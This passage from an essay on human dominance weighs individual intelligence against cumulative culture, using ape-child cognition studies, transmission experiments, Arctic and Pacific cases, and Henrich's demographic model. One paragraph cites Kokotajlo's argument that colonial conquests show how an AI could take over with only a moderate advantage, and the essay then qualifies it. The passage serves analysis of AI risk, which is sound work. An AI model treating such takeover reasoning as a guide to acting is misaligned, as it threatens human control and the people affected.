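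Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire, objected more broadly in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* that researchers usually compare middle-class Western people with captive chimpanzees and treat each group as typical of its species. Human populations differ in some of the skills at issue. For example, Inuit and Australian Aboriginal children acquire a map-like sense of space early, while many people in some farming societies acquire it late or apparently not at all. Tomasello and Call (2008) replied that there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans seemed to have more. They also said there was no evidence that Western children differ from others in basic abilities at very early ages.

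In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) liken research comparing apes with children to early intelligence tests, whose designers mistook the effects of schooling and familiarity for inborn ability. They list Herrmann and colleagues' study among nine in which differences between species were mixed up with differences in surroundings, preparation, recruitment or procedure. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things, look at things and hand things over, while most captive apes have had much less of this. In another study on the list, children beat a group of apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but two of the apes had grown up among people, and they did about as well as the children.

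*The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments* (Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer, 2011) tested the effect of upbringing more directly by comparing apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory settings with apes raised in a human-like setting rich in communication. The second group did significantly better, particularly at communication, and its scores were very similar to published scores for children of two and a half. Milder differences in upbringing seem to matter less. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020), a review, cites a study in which mother-raised and nursery-raised chimpanzees did equally well on 13 of the 16 tasks.

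Russell and colleagues' result weakens the claim that the toddlers' social advantage was inborn. It partly supports the culture explanation, because it shows how much a culture can improve what apes do with the same brain, but it does not explain why only humans produce such a culture. The effect of upbringing on apes is also limited. Kanzi, the ape in Bostrom's comparison, grew up among people and had years of language training, but most children have a larger vocabulary by the age of three.

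### Older children and other species

Another problem is that the children were two and the apes were between three and 21, so the study compared immature human brains with ape brains that were often fully grown. Children who only matched the apes at two could still have much greater individual intelligence as adults. On the other hand, the children had already been using language for about a year, and learning from other people may have raised their scores on the physical tasks. In that case, their unaided ability was lower than it looked.

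Wobber et al. (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, compared 48 children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. They also followed 44 young apes for three years. At age two, children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but children did better on social ones. By four, the children did better on physical tasks too, and their lead on social tasks had grown. The apes' physical scores remained at roughly the level of two-year-olds. Most of the apes were orphans whose ages the researchers had estimated from their weight and teeth, but the apes they followed over time showed the same pattern.

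The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this order, with the social advantage first and the physical one later. The order isn't conclusive evidence, though, because between the ages of two and four a child's brain grows and the child also hears a great deal of speech, and either could produce the later advantage with objects. An experiment to separate the two effects would have to raise children without other people, which would be unethical.

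Other researchers have repeated the tests with more animals. Schubiger and colleagues report that chimpanzees had broadly stable scores when they retook 13 of the tasks two years later. But Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) extended the comparison to birds and reported that ravens performed similarly to great apes.

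These findings make the tie between children and chimpanzees harder to interpret. Monkeys, ravens, chimpanzees and toddlers may be similarly good at reasoning about objects, or the tests may be too coarse to detect the differences among them. The tests do detect some differences, since orangutans scored below chimpanzees on space and causality. Schubiger and colleagues also note that when researchers combine many kinds of task, primates with larger brains tend to do better, with great apes near the top. This suggests that general ability varies between species and that any one set of tests may miss some of the variation.

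### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

A chimpanzee has beaten adult humans in one kind of memory test. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes a task in which five numerals appear at random places on a touch screen and are then covered by white squares. The subject must touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hide. Guessing would succeed once in 120 trials on average. The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and the shortest of these leaves almost no time to move the eyes around the screen.

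Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee, got about 80% of the trials right at every speed. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, and at 210 milliseconds they scored far below him. But Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student. Magnus Vinding's claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans therefore relies heavily on one exceptional animal. However, Inoue and Matsuzawa found that the three young chimpanzees they had trained generally did better than the three mothers.

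Practice explains at least part of Ayumu's lead. He had trained on similar tasks for years and was scored over 500 trials, while each student had only 50. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people practiced the five-numeral task and both reached his accuracy.

Ayumu may still do better than humans with larger sets of numerals. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the test into an online game and recorded about 16,500 trials by around 170 players. Sixty-six players came within five percentage points of Ayumu on five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less. With nine numerals, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, or 3%, and the best player managed 18%. Roberts and Quillinan cite reports that chimpanzees get 80% right with eight numerals, while the primatologist Frans de Waal puts the number of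 numerals at nine. The online game was also easier in one respect, because it always used consecutive numerals starting from 1, so players could sometimes work out the last one by elimination.

Nobody seems to have given people anything like Ayumu's training on eight or nine numerals, so it isn't clear whether the remaining gap is one of ability. Tetsuro Matsuzawa, who led the project, was dismayed that researchers had practised to catch up. De Waal recounts in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* that Matsuzawa could not understand why people needed to be superior in every domain. The intelligence explanation requires only that humans be better at the kinds of thinking that produce power over other species, and remembering the positions of numerals for a second or two is probably not one of them.

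### A puzzle box with three stages

Tests of individuals show who can learn a technique, but cumulative culture also requires building on what others have learned. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Lewis Dean and colleagues studied this step by giving groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four free access to a puzzle box, so that any individual could watch the others. The box had three stages, each of which depended on the one before and gave a better reward. The subject first slid a door, then pressed a button that let the door slide further, and finally turned a dial that let it slide further still.

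After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four more had reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the third stage within two and a half hours.

The children also told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they had won. Those who received more of this help got further. The chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of this and treated the box mostly as a source of food for themselves.

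These results fit the culture explanation well, but the link between help and success is a correlation. A group of quick children might both solve the box and talk about it more. Children used to light switches and toys with dials may also find such a box familiar. Because the designers had built all three stages into the box, the experiment measured how discoveries spread and combine within a group much more than how anyone invents something new.

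### Improvement without understanding

Joseph Henrich and other cultural evolution researchers make a stronger claim, that a technique can improve without anyone understanding why it works. They argue that each generation keeps the versions that work and drops the rest. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019).

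Their apparatus was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. Each of its four spokes held a weight that could slide towards the hub or the rim. Two principles govern the wheel's speed. It accelerates faster when the weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass begins in the right place. Participants worked in chains of five people. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person. The researchers also tested each participant's understanding of the wheel by asking which of two arrangements would be faster.

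The wheels got faster along the chain, but participants' understanding of them did not improve. In a second set of chains, people could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this brought no further gain in speed. Many participants inherited a theory that covered only one of the two principles and then neglected the other, so an incomplete explanation can evidently limit what people try.

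Understanding may be unnecessary because someone who tries two arrangements and passes on the faster one has improved the design, even if both were guesses. Repeated many times, this works much like natural selection. But it needs fast, reliable feedback, which the wheel provided within seconds. Someone testing a treatment for a slow disease, or deciding when to plant, has far fewer trials and much noisier results, so some understanding of causes may be worth more there.

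In *The elephant in the room* (2020), the psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that researchers have given social learning too much credit for cumulative technology. They think it depends mainly on technical reasoning, the ability to think about what physical objects can do to one another. On their account, people copy tools well because they can work out how the tools function. They get ideas from watching others, but they need technical reasoning to turn an idea into a working tool and then improve it. If they are right, individual intelligence explains part of what the culture explanation attributes to transmission.

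*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Reynaud and colleagues, 2021) reports a partial repeat of the wheel experiment. The wheels again improved along the chains, but this time understanding improved too. This conflict limits what either experiment can establish. The first still shows that wheels can improve without a measurable gain in understanding. The second suggests that such a gain often occurs, though understanding could be a result of better wheels as well as a cause, since people who are handed a fast wheel can learn from it.

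Studies of tools in everyday use provide a check on laboratory experiments. In *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* (2021), Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the bows of the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania. Designing a bow involves many compromises; for instance, a stiffer bow shoots harder but takes more strength to draw. The researchers asked Hadza men how changes in design would affect a bow's performance and compared their answers with the mechanics. The men understood some of the relationships but not others.

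The Hadza evidence falls between the two positions, since neither understanding nor copying seems to be enough by itself. Bow makers understand some of what they copy, and someone who knows why stiffness matters can adapt a design to a new kind of wood. But the bows also have good features that their makers cannot explain, as one would expect if part of the knowledge lies in the inherited design.

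### Learning what no individual invented

Two experiments published in 2024 strongly suggest that some nonhuman animals can learn from others a skill too complex to invent alone. Until recently, many researchers thought only humans could do this.

Alice Bridges and colleagues, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a box in which they had to push one tab out of the way and then push another to reach sugar water. Bees without a demonstrator failed to open it, even after up to 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by temporarily adding a reward after the first push, because the bees would not otherwise learn to do something that brought no immediate benefit. Five of the 15 bees that then spent time with these demonstrators learned the whole sequence without ever receiving the extra reward.

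Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia, described in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball inside and push the drawer shut. Two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, had the machine in their enclosures for three months, and none of them solved it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and fourteen others learned the skill.

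Both experiments are limited because humans supplied the invention by designing the task and training the first animal. Failing to solve a problem in 24 days or three months also does not prove that no bee or chimpanzee could. But the results show that an animal does not need a human brain, or even a large one, to learn from others what it would not readily invent itself. If humans crossed a one-time threshold, it was probably not simply this ability.

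The dispute over wild apes has moved in the same direction. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, write that researchers now largely agree that apes have cultures, but still dispute which kinds of social learning sustain them and what those kinds can produce. Kalan studies wild apes and Tennie studies captive ones, and findings from either setting can mislead. Captive apes may have lost their mothers early and may live in dull surroundings. Human contact may also make them more curious or better at copying. Wild apes increasingly live near people too, so they do not provide a baseline free of human influence.

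If other animals have culture, and some can learn what they did not invent, the culture explanation needs a more exact account of what makes human culture so powerful. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, starts her own garden with a piece of fungus from her mother's nest, and ants have handed down and altered their crop this way for millions of years. Morgan and Feldman think human culture is unique because it is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new kinds of things, while animal traditions can improve for a while but stay within a limited range.

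They suggest that this depends on the human ability to assemble long sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals. To make an arrow, for example, a person may first have to make glue, which requires a fire. This proposal draws on both explanations. Holding a nested plan in mind is part of individual intelligence, but its largest benefit may be that it lets a person learn much longer techniques from others and extend them. The proposal is also difficult to test, because when a tradition stops improving, an observer cannot easily tell whether it has reached a permanent limit or only paused.

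### Small differences over many generations

All these experiments measure individuals or small groups over hours, weeks or months, while human dominance developed over thousands of generations. A difference too small to notice in a laboratory could determine whether a technique survives that long.

Suppose that each individual who knows a technique has *k* observers, and that each observer acquires it with probability *p*. If *N*₀ individuals know it at the start, the expected number after *t* generations is

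N_t = N₀ × (kp)^t.

Whether a skill spreads or dies out depends on whether *kp* is above or below 1. If each expert has five observers and the copying probability is 18%, *kp* is 0.9, and the expected number of experts falls from 100 to 0.5 after 50 generations. If the copying probability is 22%, *kp* is 1.1, and the expected number rises to about 11,700. A real population would run out of learners well before then, and *k* itself depends partly on the population's size and connections. A test that gave 100 subjects from each of the two species one attempt would usually fail to detect this difference of four percentage points.

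By the same arithmetic, a large gap in scores may have little effect. If two species both have a *kp* far below 1, their techniques will die out quickly even if one copies several times as well as the other. We therefore cannot predict how much culture each species would accumulate from the 86% and 10% that Herrmann and colleagues measured.

Compounding can magnify a slight advantage in reasoning as well as one in social learning. If a slight advantage in reasoning allowed people to improve a technique by 1% in each generation and keep the improvement, the technique would be about 20 times as effective after 300 generations, or roughly 7,500 years. A psychologist who tested people from any one of those generations would find it very hard to detect that advantage.

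## Lost explorers, isolated peoples and expanding populations

Historical cases span much longer periods than these experiments. Explorers have starved in places where local people with the same native abilities lived well, and isolated communities have lost technologies and later regained them. These cases have many confounding causes that a laboratory would remove, but they test knowledge where survival and territory depended on it.

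### The Franklin expedition

In 1845, the British naval officer Sir John Franklin sailed with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route along the northern coast of North America. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) calls his expedition the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration. It had a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. In 1846 the ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When food ran short, the men abandoned the ships and tried to escape on foot. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, and lead from their tinned food may have made matters worse.

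The island lies in the heart of the territory of the Netsilik, an Inuit people. Boyd writes in his essay *Culture* that the Inuit of this region have raised their children there for at least 700 years. The name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat".

Living there took a lot of knowledge. Winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. People made their best clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and wore several layers of footwear sewn with a waterproof double stitch. Their snow houses had sunken entrance tunnels and stayed at 10 to 20 °C inside. There are no trees for firewood, so they burned seal fat in lamps carved from soapstone. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter found one of its breathing holes in the ice, probed the shape of the chamber below, and hung a bit of down over the opening. He stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours,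 until the down moved.

These techniques also depended on one another. The lamps needed seal fat, which hunters got with harpoons made partly of caribou antler. Hunting caribou took a powerful bow, and because the Inuit had no suitable wood, they strengthened driftwood, horn or antler with a web of caribou sinew. A sailor who worked out one of these techniques would still have lacked most of what he needed to use it.

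The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, drive dog sleds and catch seals. His expedition survived and was the first to sail the whole Northwest Passage. Like Franklin's men, Amundsen had not grown up with the Arctic way of life, so the comparison suggests that an outsider could learn these skills fairly quickly but could not easily invent them.

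However, Amundsen had only six men with him. Boyd and colleagues describe King William Island as rich in animals, but they also call the wider region harsh and unproductive even by Arctic standards, and note that its people lived in small groups. Perhaps 129 newcomers would have gone hungry there even if they had been expert hunters. But the crew's size cannot explain why nobody survived, since the food that supported Netsilik families could have supported a few sailors who knew how to get it.

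### Cases that ended badly

Boyd and colleagues write that the "lost European explorer experiment" has happened many times, but they do not count the parties that survived. The failures may be a biased sample, because explorers who starve tend to become more famous than those who manage.

Failed expeditions end in different ways. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes 27 experienced American frontiersmen, led by Lieutenant Isaac Strain, who set out across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854. They ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. Their only fishhook broke, they failed to make usable spears or canoes, and they repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a toad. Six died, and the other 21 lived largely on palm nuts, which damaged their teeth, until a British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes found them.

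Henrich concludes that small-brained monkeys from somewhere else would outlast people in that forest. Nobody has tested this, and monkeys are born with tastes and instincts for forest food that people largely lack. Most of Strain's men also found something to keep them alive. That is a poor result for a species that foraged for most of its history, but they fared better than Franklin's crew.

Some castaways have done well without local knowledge. Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor, lived alone on an island off Chile for more than four years from 1704. But the climate was mild, and he relied on a musket, a knife and the goats that earlier sailors had left there, none of which he could have produced himself.

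The more important limitation is that these stories cannot show that human intelligence is unimportant, because everyone in them had a human brain. The lost explorers show only that human intelligence is not enough by itself to live in an unfamiliar place. The explorers also had months or a couple of years, while the Inuit had built up their methods over many generations, and someone had to discover each part.

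### Knowledge without a discoverer

Henrich's response relies on the claim tested in the wheel experiment, that techniques can improve without anyone understanding them. His best-known example is cassava (also called manioc), a South American root crop whose bitter varieties contain cyanide. In the podcast interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that rinsing the root improves its taste and lets a person eat it without falling ill at once, but that cyanide still builds up over the long run. Populations in South America developed a much longer process that prevents this buildup.

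A cook cannot tell by taste whether the process is complete. Richerson and Boyd, in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020), note that cyanide has serious effects over time even in amounts too small to taste. A bright, impatient cook could therefore skip some of the leaching or toasting, notice no difference, and conclude that the old method wasted effort. The cook would be reasoning from the available evidence, but the change would make people less healthy.

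Henrich suggests that the method could have evolved as people copied successful families. Some families, for whatever reason, process their cassava more thoroughly than others, so they are healthier and have more children. Other people copy many of their habits, which may include the recipe. He compares this to natural selection, which can pick up small advantages given enough time. A practice with a very large benefit may spread within decades, while one with a small benefit might take a thousand years.

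The spread of bitter cassava to Africa supports part of this account. The crop arrived without the full processing method, so people ate it badly processed and developed goitre (a swelling of the thyroid gland) and other effects of cyanide. They were as intelligent as the South Americans who had the method. Henrich gives a similar example from maize, to which traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash. The ash releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra. When asked why they added ash, people told interviewers that it was their custom and was not necessary.

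But whoever invented a step may have had a good reason that later cooks forgot, and no record exists of how either recipe developed. Henrich himself expects that people began with sensible steps to deal with the bitter taste. His account is most persuasive for the later steps, whose benefits appeared slowly and were hard to notice. People probably understood part of the method and inherited the rest, much as with Hadza bows.

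### Technologies that disappeared

If knowledge is stored mainly in people's heads, a community should be able to lose it without its members becoming less intelligent. The clearest case is the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make important tools. By custom, the survivors buried the dead with their possessions, so they also lost the tools they might have copied.

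Explorers who wintered with the Polar Inuit in 1853 and 1861 reported that the group had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep in heat. They could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few fish from streams full of Arctic char. The Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks and bows had existed but could not recreate them. Around 1862, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

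This is better evidence than the Franklin story because it compares the same people at different times. People who had known the Arctic all their lives, and could picture the tools they wanted, failed to reinvent them in about 40 years. They also readopted the tools quickly, which makes it unlikely that they had given them up because they were no longer useful. The design of the new kayaks suggests where the knowledge came from. The kayaks at first resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island, and it took the next half century for them to resemble the sleeker West Greenland type again.

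The epidemic complicates the story because it would have reduced the population whatever happened to the tools, and a small, grieving community had few people to spare for experiments. The Polar Inuit also survived, though less well. Their experience shows how easily a technology can be lost when few people know it, but not how large a population must be to keep one.

Tasmania is a more famous but weaker example. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich argued in 2004 that isolation left its people with too few others to learn from, so they gradually lost complex skills. He supported this with a mathematical model in which even the best learner in a small group is often less skilled than the teacher. Writers on cultural evolution now call such losses the Tasmanian effect.

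Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that the losses were that large. Bone points are the only kind of artefact that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making. Making one involved little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. They probably gave up bone points about 4,000 years ago, at least 6,000 years after the island was cut off, which is a long delay for an effect that Henrich attributes to isolation.

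Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), left a full answer on Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in their theory depends on it. They added that a simple part can matter a great deal to a whole set of tools. A bow is useless without a bowstring, for example, and a community that cannot make strings soon has no reason to make arrows. Losing an object that was easy to make can therefore be serious, but the example does not show that bone points had such a role.

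### Ten island societies

Single cases are easy to dispute, so Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for a pattern across many islands. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) compares the tools that ten Pacific societies used to fish and gather seafood around the time of early contact with Europeans. Two earlier statistical tests had found no effect of population size, but they used groups on continents and had no data on how much contact those groups had with one another. Researchers can estimate such contact more easily on islands.

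*Poisson Regression*, a statistics tutorial, reproduces the data. The last column gives the average number of distinct parts per tool. A stick for prying shellfish off a reef has one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

| Society | Population | Contact with others | Number of tools | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 |
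| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

The number of tools rises with population, and a straight line fits best when population is on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is then 0.86, and each tenfold increase in population goes with about 23 more tools. Hawaii strongly influences this result because it has 15 times as many people as the next largest society in the table. Without Hawaii, the correlation falls to 0.68, which is still substantial but is based on only nine societies.

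Contact is less closely linked to the number of tools. Leaving Hawaii aside, the five societies with high contact averaged 38 tools and the four with low contact about 22. Yap, with high contact, had 43 tools, while Santa Cruz, with low contact and a somewhat smaller population, had 24. But the Trobriand Islands had high contact and only 19 tools, fewer than Tikopia, Santa Cruz or Manus, which all had low contact. The averages fit the idea of a collective brain, but better tools could also lead to larger populations and more contact, because an island with better canoes can feed more people and visit its neighbours more often.

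### The dispute over population size

Vaesen and colleagues looked for every study that tested population size alongside at least one rival cause, and found eight. Only two supported the effect, Kline and Boyd's and *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). The second, led by Mark Collard, who also co-wrote the critique, sampled 40 farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of their parts. The risk of food supplies failing made no detectable difference.

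In the other six studies, population size had no effect once the researchers accounted for other causes. Four found that only environmental risk predicted the complexity of tools, perhaps because people in dangerous places need more specialised equipment. Vaesen and colleagues also suggested that the two positive results could be due to division of labour, which neither study had allowed for. Large societies usually have more of it, and a full-time blacksmith can master techniques that a person who must do everything cannot.

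Henrich and colleagues replied that most of the negative studies had measured the wrong population. Their theory depends on the number of people who share ideas, which a census of one community does not measure if that community trades and intermarries with its neighbours. One dataset treated nine groups of Shoshone, a people of western North America, as separate cultures. Comparing the number of inventions found in Chicago with the city's population would be a similar mistake, since Chicagoans use inventions from everywhere.

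Henrich and colleagues also accused the critics of counting much the same data up to three times and including one study that contained no statistical test. The population figures were doubtful too. When Henrich and colleagues checked those of 15 Californian groups against another source, only one matched. For the North Foothills Yokuts, one source gave 360 people and the other gave 3,900, and errors of that size could easily hide a real effect.

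This reply is a strong criticism of the negative studies, but it makes the theory harder to test. If nobody can say how many people shared ideas in the past, the same groups cannot count as evidence for the theory either. Henrich and colleagues argued that specialisation is partly a result of accumulating knowledge, because no individual can learn everything once there is enough to know. That is plausible, but it means researchers cannot cleanly separate the two causes in existing societies.

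Vaesen and colleagues answered in a further letter, *Reply to Henrich et al*, and called the Tasmanian effect a red herring in its subtitle. Later work has not settled the matter. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) describes findings on both sides and cites suggestions that population size is a better predictor among food producers than among hunter-gatherers. Either side can explain such a difference, because farming groups tend to have clearer boundaries, which makes their populations easier to measure, but they also have more specialists.

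Laboratory results also conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups developed better skills and small groups lost complex ones. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues found the reverse with paper planes. The planes flew further over the generations when people could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four. The extra examples may have overloaded their working memory. Having more people to learn from may therefore help only when learners can tell which of them to copy.

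The best-supported conclusion for human dominance is that small, isolated populations can lose useful technology, and that contact with other groups helps people acquire it. It remains uncertain whether population size drives progress in general, and how strongly.

### Conquest between human groups

The cases so far concern survival in a difficult environment. Dominance also involves conflicts of interest, and human groups with different knowledge have often fought over land. Henrich describes the last several thousand years as a series of expansions, such as that of Bantu-speaking peoples through Africa, in which one population spread at the expense of others.

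Henrich's Arctic example is the spread of the Inuit from northern Alaska to Greenland. They had bows and arrows, dog sleds, boats for whaling, and social customs that kept distant communities in touch. The Dorset, who already lived in the region, had no bows. Henrich thinks their ancestors probably had better technology but lost some of it after they scattered and their languages grew apart. He says the Inuit outcompeted the Dorset and eventually exterminated them. Archaeologists are less sure how the Dorset disappeared. They disagree about how much contact the two peoples had, and a changing climate or disease may also have contributed. None of these explanations relies on differences in individual intelligence.

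The decisive knowledge can be about how to organize a society rather than how to make weapons. Henrich also told Patel about an expansion that began in northern Australia about 6,000 years ago and eventually covered seven-eighths of the continent. The people who spread had new marriage rules and large ceremonies that brought many communities together, sometimes for months. These ties would have helped them exchange techniques and presumably find allies.

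The Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who ruled millions of people. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, uses these conquests to argue that a small force can sometimes take control of a large region quickly with only a moderate advantage in technology and strategy. He infers that an AI might not need an overwhelming lead either.

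The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, none of which they had developed themselves. Pizarro also knew that Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler hostage, and he used the same tactic. The Incas had no account of what had happened in Mexico. The few hundred Spaniards brought with them the knowledge of a much larger population, so their success does not imply that they were born more intelligent. A group that uses accumulated knowledge can be far smaller than the one that produced it.

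However, the small number of Spaniards is misleading. Cortés had the support of the Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs, who made up the great majority of the army that besieged the capital. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in 1520 and killed hundreds of them, the survivors recovered in Tlaxcalan territory. Smallpox then reached the capital and killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. In Peru, Pizarro faced an empire that a civil war had just divided, and the previous emperor may have died in an epidemic that came from Europe.

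Kokotajlo included a Portuguese commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, partly to answer the objection about disease. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso seized important ports around the Indian Ocean, where people had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. This suggests that disease was not always necessary for conquest. But Afonso took ports that he could attack and supply by sea, and he did not conquer the great inland states, so his case is evidence for a narrower kind of control.

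The evidence from the conquests also has a selection problem, much like the evidence from lost explorers. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida with equipment similar to that of Cortés. Only four reached Mexico, after living for years among the local peoples. The European knowledge that helped Cortés overthrow an empire was of little use to men who had no allies and could not feed themselves. The conquests show that unequal knowledge can bring rapid control without unequal intelligence, but they do not show that it usually does.

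### Two explanations of human success

The evidence from explorers and lost tools is part of a long-running debate about why people can live almost anywhere. The psychologist Steven Pinker, along with John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and others, holds that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". In this view, other animals depend on mental abilities suited to particular problems, while people can reason about cause and effect in new situations and so work out, within their own lifetimes, how to make a trap or extract a poison. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich answer that humans occupy a "cultural niche", because no individual is clever enough to work out everything needed to live in even one habitat.

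Both sides accept that individual intelligence and social learning matter. Supporters of the cognitive niche accept that people learn from one another and that knowledge accumulates like a ratchet. They think this saves effort, because many people can easily learn a solution that one person worked out. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. Richerson and Boyd later gave individual intelligence a key role in creating and selecting the ideas that become traditions.

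The main disagreement is over whether the effort people save by copying is enough to explain human success. Boyd and colleagues argue that it is not. Suppose that knowing the right technique is worth 10 units to a person and that the effort of working it out alone takes away 3, leaving 7. Imitators avoid that effort, so imitation spreads. But the more people copy one another, the more often they copy techniques that a changing environment has made outdated. Imitation keeps spreading until imitators are right only 70% of the time and so also average 7. At that point the population is no better off than when nobody imitated.

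To help a population, social learning therefore has to do more than save effort. It can help if people work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard, if they add small improvements to what they inherit, or if they copy the most successful people. All of these require some judgement, but much less than inventing a kayak would. The argument corrects the simplest version of the cognitive niche but leaves open a version in which better reasoning supplies many of the improvements.

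Boyd and colleagues also point out that other animals vary widely in cognitive ability, yet none lives in anything like the range of habitats that humans do. Chimpanzees solve problems that monkeys can't, and monkeys are much better at solving problems than opossums. In 2011 they wrote that there is a sharp break in cultural learning between humans and all other animals. Later experiments with bumblebees and chimpanzees make that break look less sharp, though no other animal has yet built up technology on the human scale.

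A nineteenth-century change in kayak design shows how closely the two processes can combine. Hunters in West Greenland could not fire guns from their kayaks because the boats veered off course while they took aim. In 1824, a respected hunter named Jens Reimer began to experiment, first by trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not work, and then by attaching a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him, but their rudders were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders kept the kayaks steady, and hunters improved them over the next 50 years. Reimer had reasoned his way to a rudder, as Pinker would expect, but the design that worked came from hunters who copied his badly.

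## Models of how knowledge accumulates

An imperfect copy is usually worse than the original, but occasionally it is better, as with Reimer's rudder. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) modeled this process mathematically to find how many learners a population needs to retain a skill.

### Henrich's equation

The model follows a single skill, such as making fishhooks, in a population with N learners in each generation. All of them try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The typical learner falls short of that person by α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Learners also guess, experiment and make different mistakes, so their results vary, and β measures how widely. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but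 a few may end up better.

In a Gumbel distribution, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Learners start from that person's level and lose α − 0.577β on average. (The mean of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner does slightly better than the typical one.) Subtracting the loss from the head start gives the change in average skill per generation:

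change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

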